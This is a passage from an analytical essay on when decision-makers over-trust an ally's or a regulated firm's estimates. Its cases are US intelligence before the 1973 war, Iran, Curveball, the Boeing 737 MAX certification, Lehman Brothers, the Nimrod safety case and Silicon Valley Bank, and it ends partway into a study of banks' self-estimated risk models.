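In December 1973 an interagency team completed a secret post-mortem. They called the available intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" but said analysts had drawn starkly wrong conclusions from it. They described Merrick's forecast as a "case of wisdom lost". According to Cohen and Davis, they also partly blamed trust in Israeli analysis, which had led American analysts to look mainly for signs that the Arabs wanted a peaceful solution.

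General Daniel Graham led the team. Vanetik and Shalom, in *כישלון המודיעין האמריקני בדרך אל מלחמת יום הכיפורים*, a Hebrew study of the American failure, credit him with using the word "conception" for the underlying mistake before an Israeli inquiry made the term famous. In Israel it referred to the belief that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had a stronger air force, probably around 1975, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. Graham himself had asked a CIA expert for a briefing on 4 October, and the expert had said he doubted there would be an attack.

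In his first public explanation, in late October 1973, defence secretary James Schlesinger told reporters that an enemy's intentions are harder to judge than its capabilities. He didn't mention Israel then, but later spoke of having turned to the Israelis, who had said that the Arabs "wouldn't dare attack".

Ray Cline, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, made his remark about being "brainwashed" in front of Kissinger, who didn't contradict him. Cline had signed Merrick's forecast in May, but according to the Department of Defense's history, his bureau was among the agencies that assured Kissinger before the war that Egypt and Syria weren't preparing a massive attack. If so, the bureau had abandoned a correct forecast. Merrick, however, remembered his colleagues defending it to the end.

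Charles Allen, a CIA analyst who helped write the estimate of 4 October, gave the most direct testimony. He said in 2013 that "the vigor with which the Israeli intelligence services responded" to American questions had "a tremendous effect on agency assessments". He was in a position to know how he and his colleagues had formed their views, but he was speaking almost forty years later. He, Cline and Schlesinger also had an obvious reason to share the blame with an ally.

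### Why the two governments' estimates weren't independent

In the first days of October, Kissinger had three reassurances, one from Dinitz and two from American agencies. If Allen is right, Israel's replies had already influenced the agencies' estimates. Treating the three as independent would then be the kind of double counting that Enke and Zimmermann studied.

Cohen and Davis argue that American agencies treated Israeli reports like their own, even though Israel was selective about what it shared. This selection made Israel's army look stronger, and the Arab threat weaker, than they were.

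But two governments can also agree because they have drawn the same lesson from the same events. William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East for Nixon's national security staff, recalled that the war of 1967 had left an impression of the Israelis as "amazingly competent" and of the Arabs as unable to achieve anything by force. The Soviet leaders were arming the Arabs and had no reason to rely on Israel's opinion. Yet according to Burr, they too thought renewed fighting unlikely in the weeks before the 1973 war, until Sadat told them of his decision. When the war came, they called it a gross miscalculation because they were sure the Arabs would lose. American officials might therefore have believed in Israel's superiority without any reassurance from Israel.

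A government that wants a second opinion needs to know which of these explanations is right. If the error came from the ally's reports, it could ask some of its analysts to work without them. But if everyone had drawn the same lesson from 1967, those analysts would probably make the same mistake, and they would do better to start from different evidence, as the NSA's specialists did.

Kissinger later said that Israel's fear of American pressure for concessions had given it a "vested interest in belittling Arab threats", which was a reason to discount its reassurances. American analysts had partly recognised this at the time. The CIA remarked in a weekly summary of 11 May 1973 that Israel might be less relaxed than it had indicated. Cohen and Davis find no sign that analysts trusted Israel's reports any less as a result.

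Kissinger's point was less obvious beforehand than he made it sound, because Israel could also gain from exaggerating the danger. The CIA historian Matthew Penney writes that American agencies expected Israel to plead for help if it faced a major attack, so the absence of a plea would have looked reassuring. When Israel did ask for weapons, on the second day of the war, Schlesinger suspected it of exaggerating the danger. An official in September could have argued either that Israel's statements understated the threat or that they overstated it.

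It is more plausible that Israel passed on a sincere but mistaken estimate, and kept some of its doubts to itself, than that its leaders knew war was coming and hid it. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had repeatedly told Meir that Egypt wouldn't risk a war, and more than 2,000 Israeli soldiers died in the one that followed.

### Other explanations for the surprise

Cohen and Davis attribute the failure mainly to the belief that a much stronger Israel would deter any attack, and there is good evidence that some Americans had their own reasons for believing this. In April 1973 Schlesinger, then Director of Central Intelligence, told Kissinger that any military move by Sadat would be "an act of desperation". The next month Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, told Kissinger that Sadat was not bright but could think a few moves ahead. Kissinger disagreed, saying, "He shows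 no capacity for thinking moves ahead." Eban had the higher opinion of Sadat, so Kissinger can't have got his contempt for Sadat from Eban.

Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*, argues that British and American analysts understood very well that a limited victory would serve Sadat's political aims. This contradicts the common view that they couldn't imagine why he would start a war he expected to lose. In her account, they went wrong by underestimating what the Egyptian army could do. The CIA's May estimate supports her, although Kissinger and other senior officials seem to have understood Sadat less well than the analysts did.

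Israeli influence is also easiest to document on military capability. Rezk reports that when a British colonel predicted an Egyptian attack, a general dismissed the idea because the Israelis insisted that their defences on the Suez Canal were impregnable. The colonel was probably John Davies, who, according to Keeley, had become convinced by the growing volume of signals between the Egyptians and the Soviets. The American records leave such details uncertain, but in the British case an officer drew a warning from independent data and his superior rejected it explicitly on an ally's word. However, this account rests on the recollections of intelligence veterans, not on a document from the time.

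In May, the CIA's analysts wrote that Egypt might attack even though it expected to lose. In October, they treated the near-certainty of an Arab defeat as a reason to expect no attack. This contradicted their earlier reasoning, so a low opinion of Egypt's army doesn't fully explain the American mistake.

Changes at the CIA may have contributed to this lapse. William Colby, who had become Director of Central Intelligence about a month before the war, was reorganising how the agency produced its estimates, and the new system was still in disarray. Several of the agency's most knowledgeable Middle East specialists had moved to other work, and their replacements may have found it harder to contradict an ally with a famous record. But the reorganisation can't be the main cause, because the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Israelis reached the same conclusion without it.

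Sadat's earlier threats also made the new warnings less convincing. He had declared 1971 the year of decision and then done nothing, and an apparent crisis in May 1973 had passed without an attack. Cohen and Davis reply that Sadat's preparations in 1973 were different because other Arab countries had made expensive commitments to them, including the transfer of more than fifty Mirage aircraft to Egypt. But the CIA had reported those transfers in May, and no war had followed by September, so an analyst could reasonably have regarded the aircraft as part of the bluff.

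Egypt also skilfully disguised its preparations as an exercise, and most of its soldiers didn't know that war was coming until the morning they crossed the canal. The deception explains Israel's surprise better than Washington's, because one of the CIA's own sources had described the disguise in mid-September. For anyone who believed that report, troop movements that looked like training were no longer reassuring.

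Kissinger kept important information from the analysts. Colby later complained to him that he could have done a better job if the White House hadn't withheld material such as Brezhnev's warnings and Sadat's private messages. Cohen and Davis think the CIA would almost certainly have reassessed the danger if it had known about them. That seems too confident, because the same analysts had rejected a detailed Syrian attack plan and many intercepted signals, which were more direct evidence than Brezhnev's general warning. They might easily have dismissed the warning as a negotiating tactic, as Kissinger did.

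### Whether anyone wanted to believe Israel

Kissinger had a reason to hope that the Israelis were right, because he wanted to wait. The administration had decided to postpone any diplomatic initiative until after Israel's October elections. On 10 September he told Dinitz that the pressure to act could be delayed but not stopped, and that he felt "no immediate pressure". He expected the Arabs to realise that they had no military option and come to Washington for help. If Egypt was about to attack, waiting was a mistake, and he would have had to press Israel for concessions during an election campaign.

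But the belief may have come before the policy. Someone who sincerely thought war unlikely would have seen little harm in waiting a few months, and Kissinger had formed his low opinion of Sadat by May. Officials who took the danger seriously wanted to act sooner. In June, Secretary of State William Rogers proposed secret talks between Egypt and Israel, partly because he feared a war. Nixon stopped him, ostensibly because the White House was waiting to hear from Brezhnev. Burr suspects that neither Nixon nor Kissinger wanted Rogers to get the credit, so personal rivalry explains this decision at least as well as wishful thinking.

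Kissinger's conduct on 30 September also counts against the idea that he was protecting a comfortable belief. He looked for possible bad news, first from the ambassador and then from his own agencies. But much of this is his own account, and he wasn't a reliable witness. At the same staff meeting he called it "total nonsense" that Washington had urged Israel not to strike first, although on the morning of 6 October he had reported to Nixon that he had told the Israelis there must be no pre-emptive strike. His assistant Lawrence Eagleburger supported part of the account, recalling that Kissinger had read the raw intelligence and concluded before the agencies did that Sadat would attack, "but too late all the same".

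The clearest hint of wishful thinking is how officials received Israel's final warning. For a week they had accepted Israel's word that no attack was coming, but when it reported on the morning of 6 October that one was imminent, several doubted it. According to one account, Colby told colleagues that neither side was starting a war and that each was reacting to the other. Schlesinger remarked that if the Israelis hadn't started it, "it's the first time in 20 years", and wondered whether their story was a cover for their own attack. Wishful thinking would explain why officials believed the reassurances more readily than the warning, but they also had a sensible reason for doubt, because Israel had struck first in 1967 and would naturally want to blame the Arabs for any new war.

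Kissinger's timetable can't explain why the CIA's analysts were wrong. They had no obvious stake in Israel's election date, yet they seem to have been more confident than he was. Bénabou's model of denial doesn't fit Kissinger well, since it predicts denial mainly among people who can do little about a danger, and he could have put pressure on both sides.

### Applying the three tests

The question of who held contrary independent data has different answers for Kissinger and for the analysts.

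| Evidence | Kissinger | CIA analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian talk of war in the secret channel | Heard it directly | Little or no access |
| Brezhnev's warnings | Heard them directly | No access |
| The State Department's May forecast | Knew of the dispute and tried to settle it | Other agencies, including theirs, disagreed with it |
| Reports of a Syrian attack plan | Asked the CIA to assess them | Judged that an attack would be hopeless |
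| NSA intercepts | Unclear how many he saw | Received large numbers, but not all |
| Meir's message of 5 October | Apparently saw it the next morning | Unclear |

The analysts and Kissinger both had good reasons to worry that didn't come from Israel. The analysts had better evidence of military preparations, while Kissinger had better evidence of Egyptian and Soviet thinking. Nobody seems to have put this evidence together, partly because of Kissinger's secrecy.

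It is harder to show that Israel's estimate changed American decisions. Allen's recollection, the post-mortem and Keating's account of the telegrams all suggest that it influenced the analysts. But American officials had already called an early attack irrational in May, long before the final week of reassurances. Without those reassurances, the CIA would probably have expressed more doubt, perhaps putting the odds closer to even, but it might not have predicted war. Dinitz's word evidently wasn't enough for Kissinger, who went on to consult his own agencies. If Kissinger over-trusted Israel, he did so mainly through American analysts whose views were less independent than they appeared.

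Relying heavily on Israel's estimate was defensible in the summer of 1973. Israel had an excellent record and was watching the Arab armies closely, and the signs of war were ambiguous. By 4 October, however, the NSA's briefer had contradicted the Israelis outright, and the Israelis themselves were asking for guidance. Israel's own doubts were a reason to give its estimate less weight, although it isn't clear how many CIA analysts knew about them. The charge of over-trust is therefore strongest against the analysts in the last two days before the war. It is much weaker against Kissinger, who did ask for a second opinion, although he had done much to reduce the quality of that opinion.

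### Iran and the source called Curveball

A few years later, American officials made a different mistake in Iran, where they had far less contrary evidence to discount. The United States depended on the Shah as its main ally in the Persian Gulf, and its diplomats and intelligence officers had little contact with his opponents, partly because they feared offending him. In August 1978 CIA analysts judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation, but the Shah fled the following January.

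The CIA asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out what had gone wrong, and he later published his post-mortem in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He found that very few analysts worked on Iranian politics and that they received little independent reporting on the opposition, especially its religious wing. They also assumed that the Shah would use force if his position became truly dangerous. Events could hardly disprove this belief, because the analysts took his restraint as evidence that the danger wasn't very great. In effect, they were deferring to his judgement of his own situation, which they inferred from his behaviour. But he was indecisive, and seriously ill with a cancer they didn't know about.

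By the first test, much of this failure was ignorance rather than over-trust, but the ignorance came partly from earlier trust. Officials who believed that the Shah had his country under control saw little reason to offend him by cultivating his enemies, and so lost their best chance of learning otherwise. They could see the demonstrations of 1978, as anyone could, but they lacked the knowledge of the opposition that would have helped them judge how much the demonstrations mattered.

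Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies relied heavily on a source whom an ally controlled. "Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and claimed that Iraq had built mobile plants for making biological weapons. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on what he told them, but wouldn't let the Americans interview him. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, found in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from him. When American agencies stated in October 2002 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants, they were relying almost entirely on him.

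American officials had several reasons to doubt Curveball. One who met him briefly in 2000 thought he might have a hangover, and was surprised that he spoke good English, because the Germans had said he spoke none. In autumn 2002 a German intelligence officer told a senior CIA official that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator. CIA officers who handled human sources argued with the agency's weapons analysts about whether to believe him. The analysts were impressed by the detail in his account and by the technical points they had confirmed, though he could have found some of these on the internet. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used Curveball's claims in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA did not question Curveball directly until 2004, and then it withdrew his reports.

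The analysts over-trusted Curveball, and they would have done better to defer to the German officer who doubted him. Giving an ally's opinion less weight would have helped in October 1973, but it would have made this mistake worse. In both cases, American analysts gave more weight to the part of the ally's message that agreed with what they already believed. In 1973 that part was Israel's confidence, and in 2002 it was Curveball's story.

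### The cases that nobody investigates

All three cases were investigated because they ended badly. In early May 1973, American officials studied many of the same warning signs that would reappear in the autumn and concluded in a paper that Sadat wouldn't attack within the next six weeks. They were right, so nobody investigated how they had reached that conclusion or how much they had relied on Israel. If Egypt had attacked that month, historians would now cite the paper as an intelligence failure.

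A collection of failures can't show whether deference makes failure more likely. Suppose officials face 100 alarms, follow an ally's estimate in 80 of them and are wrong 4 times. In the other 20 they rely on their own judgement and are wrong twice. Investigators who studied only the six failures would find that the officials had deferred in four of them, and might well blame deference. Yet the officials were wrong only 5% of the time when they deferred, compared with 10% when they didn't. To discover this, the investigators would also have to study the 94 alarms that the officials got right.

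An account of over-trust would also need to include the opposite mistake of rejecting an accurate estimate. In 1941 Stalin dismissed British warnings that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union, partly because he suspected Britain of trying to draw him into the war. Like Kissinger in his later remarks about Israel, he considered why another government might want to mislead him.

Merrick's forecast presents a similar problem. People remember it because it came true, but its value as evidence depends on how often his bureau gave similar odds for wars that never happened. Checking this would require a complete set of the bureau's forecasts, and even the successful ones can be hard to find. The historian William Burr first asked Merrick for a copy of his memorandum in 1998. He then searched archives and filed requests with the State Department and the CIA for fifteen years before the CIA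 gave him one.

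## Official inquiries into regulators with inside access

Official inquiries also start from disasters, but their investigators often see far more of the record than historians do. The court-appointed examiner of the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, for example, reviewed about 35 million pages. With that much evidence, investigators can sometimes tell whether officials believed a firm's estimate or doubted it and did nothing.

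### How Boeing staff certified Boeing's aircraft

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. MCAS took readings from only one of the aircraft's two sensors of that type, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

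The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design in March 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. Under a system of delegated certification, the FAA sets the safety standards and lets a manufacturer's staff decide whether parts of a design meet them. These staff legally represent the FAA, although the manufacturer pays them. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system at the time, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

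The FAA has a sensible reason to delegate certification work to Boeing. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers, and argues that the agency could never reproduce the company's expertise. But an engineer who checks her employer's design relies on her employer's data, and may worry about her career if she objects. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived potential undue pressure in their work.

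Delegation also makes important changes easier to miss. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further each time it activated. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that FAA test pilots knew of the change, while key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they didn't. According to the inspector general's report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both sides had followed the established process.

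### What the FAA accepted and what Boeing hid

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. The FAA's own guidance allowed this assumption, so the regulator's agreement was weak evidence that the assumption was true. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the tail's movement, not the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. The Lion Air crew faced a confusing number of alerts while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

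Boeing had better evidence and kept it from the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and described the result as catastrophic. The House committee found that several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and never told the agency.

Boeing also had a reason to play down the new MCAS software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. In 2016 its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who made that decision believed the software still worked only at high speed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about this. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year.

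These facts weaken the charge that the FAA over-trusted Boeing about MCAS before the first crash, because officials can't give too little weight to a test result they have never seen. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports the committee's finding that Boeing withheld crucial information in several critical instances, and notes that Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. But Boeing didn't hide the assumption about pilots, and the FAA could have tested it.

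A dispute over the MAX's rudder cables is better evidence of over-trust, because FAA managers accepted Boeing's judgement over that of their own experts. FAA specialists thought debris from a failing engine could cut the cables and wanted Boeing to protect them. Boeing replied that the change was impractical, and the managers sided with the company. They may have been right, since the cables played no part in either crash, but the House committee saw the episode as part of a wider pattern of favouring Boeing.

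### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had far better grounds for doubt. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to cut power to the motor that moves the tail. In early December its engineers completed a risk analysis predicting about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

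That decision was less reckless than it may seem from the figure of 15 accidents, because most of them were predicted to happen years later, when thousands of MAX aircraft would be in service. Suppose the 15 accidents are spread evenly across 4,800 aircraft that each fly for 30 years, or one accident per 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of 350 would then have about a 2.4% chance of a fatal accident in eight months. That is still a very high risk for a modern airliner, but an official might accept it briefly if she expected a reliable repair and feared the disruption of grounding the fleet.

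However, the FAA's analysis assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would follow the directive and regain control. If 1 crew in 10 failed instead of 1 in 100, the chance of an accident in the illustration would rise from 2.4% to more than 20%. The FAA had calculated the risk itself, but like Boeing's safety assessment, its calculation depended on pilots reacting well.

There was already some evidence against this assumption. Two crews had faced the fault on the Lion Air aircraft, and one had crashed. If 99 crews in 100 could cope, the chance of a crash in the first two encounters was only 2%. The other crew had landed safely the day before with the help of a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit and told them which switches to use. His role became public only in March 2019. Neither crew had seen the FAA's directive, so the agency had some reason to expect later crews to do better, although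 the directive didn't mention MCAS.

After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day and European regulators followed. On 12 March 2019 the FAA said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents. The agency wanted proof that the crashes had the same cause, whereas other regulators thought two similar losses of a new aircraft were reason enough to ground it.

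It is hard to tell how much Boeing contributed to the delay. The company insisted that the MAX was safe and that pilots already had a suitable procedure, but the FAA could have reached the same decision from its own analysis. The agency certainly relied on Boeing to deliver the repair in time. The House committee blamed regulatory capture, and its best evidence is that managers overruled specialists. The December decision is weaker evidence because officials who had merely misjudged the risk would have made the same choice.

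### Delegation since the crashes

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, such as details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It also stops the FAA from delegating decisions about critical or novel features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. If the FAA applies this rule properly, it should catch another untested four-second assumption. But Congress later exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from the Act's deadline for modern cockpit alerting systems, in return for other safety changes.

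The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021, but he still doubted that the agency's oversight could identify serious new risks among the staff it had delegated work to. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) adds that the FAA was still short of engineering resources.

Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. If they were right, Boeing influenced the tests that should have replaced its own assumption about reaction times with independent measurements.

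The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated authority. It stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. According to View from the Wing, officials tried to restore this authority in 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. The plan was halted after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024.

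In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From September that year, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) said it had seen comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks allows a good comparison because both groups inspected aircraft from the same production lines. The comparison would be less persuasive if Boeing's inspectors recorded the results in their own weeks, since lenient inspectors could report as few faults as strict ones. It also tested a different part of the system from the one that failed in 2017. Every MAX with the dangerous version of MCAS could have passed a perfect final inspection, because it matched the design the FAA had approved. Boeing still can't approve the design of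 a new model alone. The FAA approved the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026 after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

### What regulators inside Lehman Brothers knew

Government staff worked inside the investment bank Lehman Brothers for six months before it failed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised Lehman under a programme the bank had joined in 2005. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010) records that in March 2008, after Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, the New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, began monitoring investment banks on site every day. SEC staff said Lehman gave them everything they asked for.

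Both agencies concentrated on Lehman's liquidity pool, the cash and easily sold assets it could use if lenders withdrew. In June 2008, Citibank demanded a $2 billion deposit to keep processing Lehman's trades. Lehman couldn't take the money back without disrupting its business, but still counted it in the pool. It also counted almost all of the $5 billion in collateral it gave JPMorgan. The deposit and collateral together made up about 17.5% of the $40 billion pool Lehman reported. *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the examiner's testimony to Congress, describes what each agency had known.

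| Asset in the reported pool | SEC | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion deposit at Citibank | Knew in June | Learned in late August |
| $5 billion of collateral at JPMorgan | Learned on 12 September that the pool included it | Knew of the collateral by July, and that the pool included it by 20 August |

SEC staff didn't accept Lehman's figure for its liquidity pool. They subtracted the Citibank deposit from their own estimate but didn't make Lehman correct the number it gave investors. One SEC official told the bankruptcy examiner that the agency was comfortable with firms publishing figures they had worked out with their accountants, even though the SEC's own standard was stricter.

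The agencies also seem to have required no action after Lehman failed their tests. The New York Fed designed two scenarios based on the run on Bear Stearns, and Lehman would have needed another $84 billion to survive one and $15 billion to survive the other. Lehman then failed a third test, but passed its own version, which used similar assumptions, with $13.1 billion to spare. The agencies can't have thought Lehman was safe, since in June the vice chairman of the Federal Reserve wrote that the question was "when and how" it would go out of business.

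Neither agency thought it was its job to intervene. The New York Fed saw itself as a lender to Lehman, and its president said it could not change the bank's behaviour. The SEC's chairman said his agency had authority only over Lehman's brokerage subsidiary, but Valukas disagreed, citing the programme's rules and the chairman's earlier testimony. The agencies gave these explanations after the collapse, when each had reason to blame another, but the explanations fit what both did at the time.

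The SEC seems to have over-trusted Lehman about the JPMorgan collateral. In August it learned that JPMorgan wanted more, and a Lehman executive assured it that this wouldn't affect Lehman's liquidity pool. SEC staff already knew that Lehman had counted one deposit in the pool that it couldn't freely use, yet they didn't ask whether there were others. On 12 September, an SEC official realised that other banks had claims on almost the entire pool. Lehman had announced two days earlier that the pool held $41 billion, but by 12 September it held less than $2 billion that Lehman could readily turn into cash. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

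Lehman was more successful at hiding the size of its debts from the SEC. At the end of each quarter, it used an accounting device called Repo 105 to move up to $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet. The SEC's generous access was of limited use because its supervisors didn't know what to ask for. Valukas found no evidence that Lehman had refused any request for information, and no sign that the SEC had asked the basic questions that might have exposed the practice.

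Valukas didn't recommend specific rules, and he wasn't certain that even the most active regulator could have saved Lehman. But he argued that if the SEC had made Lehman disclose the Citibank deposit in June, Lehman probably couldn't have kept counting larger sums as liquid later. The SEC closed its supervision programme within two weeks of the bankruptcy. In 2010 Congress created a council to coordinate financial regulators, and from January 2015 new rules stopped large banks from counting assets pledged to others towards their required liquidity. These changes address problems that Valukas described, but lawmakers were already working on reform when he reported.

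### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, with all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and caught fire, as the judge who investigated the loss explained in a later speech (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a document that should have identified this danger.

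A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The manufacturer lists the hazards, such as fuel near a hot pipe, and estimates how likely and how serious each one is. It then shows what controls each hazard, such as insulation or regular inspections, and argues that the remaining risk is tolerable. A hazard stays open until this is done. The manufacturer has to set out its reasoning, but the method is useful only if somebody else checks that reasoning for mistakes.

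The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the contractor responsible for the aircraft's design, did the first two phases but left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. One of these was H73, the risk of fire around the hot pipe. Such a fire probably destroyed XV230. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly.

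*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the ministry's project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and that QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, signed it off though its staff hadn't read them at all. Both relied on what BAE had said at the meetings, so QinetiQ's approval added nothing to the project team's, even though the two signatures could have been mistaken for separate checks.

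The project team later assessed the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as tolerable. Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, since a hazard with a 2% chance of destroying an aircraft in any given year would leave a fleet unharmed for 30 years more than half the time. The fleet was also ageing and had a history of fuel leaks. Officials might have made the same mistake with a more honest contractor, because they had their own reasons to expect good news.

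BAE misled the ministry, but the ministry could have discovered the truth by reading the reports BAE had handed over, which showed the open hazards. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that BAE responded to the inquiry by saying nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. Even if that were true, it wouldn't excuse the unfinished assessments.

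The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). One result was the authority itself, which began work in April 2010 as a regulator for military aircraft, separate from the teams that managed them. The government rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", which was meant to remind authors to look for danger instead of setting out to prove that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave also wanted the documents to be shorter and easier to understand, and Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six principles he proposed for writing them. An open hazard is harder to hide in a short document, and harder for the person signing it to miss.

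### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the Fed's supervision of the bank, which was published the following month. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had criticised its liquidity planning in 2021 and its management in 2022. They were slow to recognise how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and when they did find problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough.

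Some of the delay came from the supervisors' working habits. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In the second half of 2022, they were preparing a formal agreement to require improvements, but they hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed. The supervisors had already put their disagreement in writing, so wanting more evidence didn't mean they believed the bank.

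Supervisors were too trusting about one important risk. The bank held many long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Its own models showed that it was exceeding its limits, and in 2022 it changed the models' assumptions so that the danger looked smaller. When the bank failed, supervisors still rated its management of this risk as satisfactory but were planning to lower the rating.

Barr recommended stricter rules on capital, liquidity and interest-rate risk, and faster action when a bank ignored warnings. He had favoured tougher regulation before the failure and was judging an institution he helped to run, so his explanation deserves some caution. The main rule changes were not final by the end of 2025. In November that year, under new leadership, the Fed published instructions for supervisors to concentrate on risks that could seriously damage a bank's finances and spend less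 time on procedural faults.

### Applying the three tests

| Case | Contrary independent data? | Did the firm's estimate change the decision? | Did it deserve less weight at the time? | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX before the first crash | Little about MCAS | Yes | Partly, as nobody had properly tested the pilot assumption | Concealment and ignorance |
| MAX after the first crash | Yes | Unclear | Yes | A misjudged risk, with some over-trust |
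| Lehman Brothers | Yes | Mostly no, except on the JPMorgan collateral | Yes | Inaction |
| Nimrod | Some, including past fuel leaks | Yes | Yes | Over-trust, helped by a misleading handover |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes | Mostly no, except on interest-rate risk | Yes | Slow action |

Nimrod is the clearest case of over-trust, although the ministry had less independent data than the bank supervisors did. The most damaging evidence was in the contractor's own reports. A decision-maker can therefore find weaknesses in a partner's conclusions by reading the partner's documents instead of relying on its summary.

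More independent data would probably have helped most with the MAX, where a simulator test with realistic alarms could have shown that pilots needed longer than four seconds. It would have helped much less with Lehman or Silicon Valley Bank, because supervisors already disbelieved important parts of what the banks told them. The supervisors needed clear authority to intervene and a deadline for using it.

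## Statistical and field studies of bank supervisors and auditors

Economists have studied records of thousands of examinations, loans and audits, most of which ended without a disaster, whereas inquiries start from a failure. The best studies also include a comparison, such as a second supervisor's examination of the same bank.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders will lose before its depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, many large banks use their own models to calculate that minimum. The bank estimates the chance that each firm it lends to will default within a year, and the higher the estimate, the more capital it must hold against the loan. Supervisors approve the model, but the bank produces the estimates and benefits when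 they are low.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans to test whether this incentive affected the figures. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the models. Supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans, and the whole process could take five years. The banks also estimated default risk for loans whose models were still awaiting approval, although those estimates had no effect on capital.

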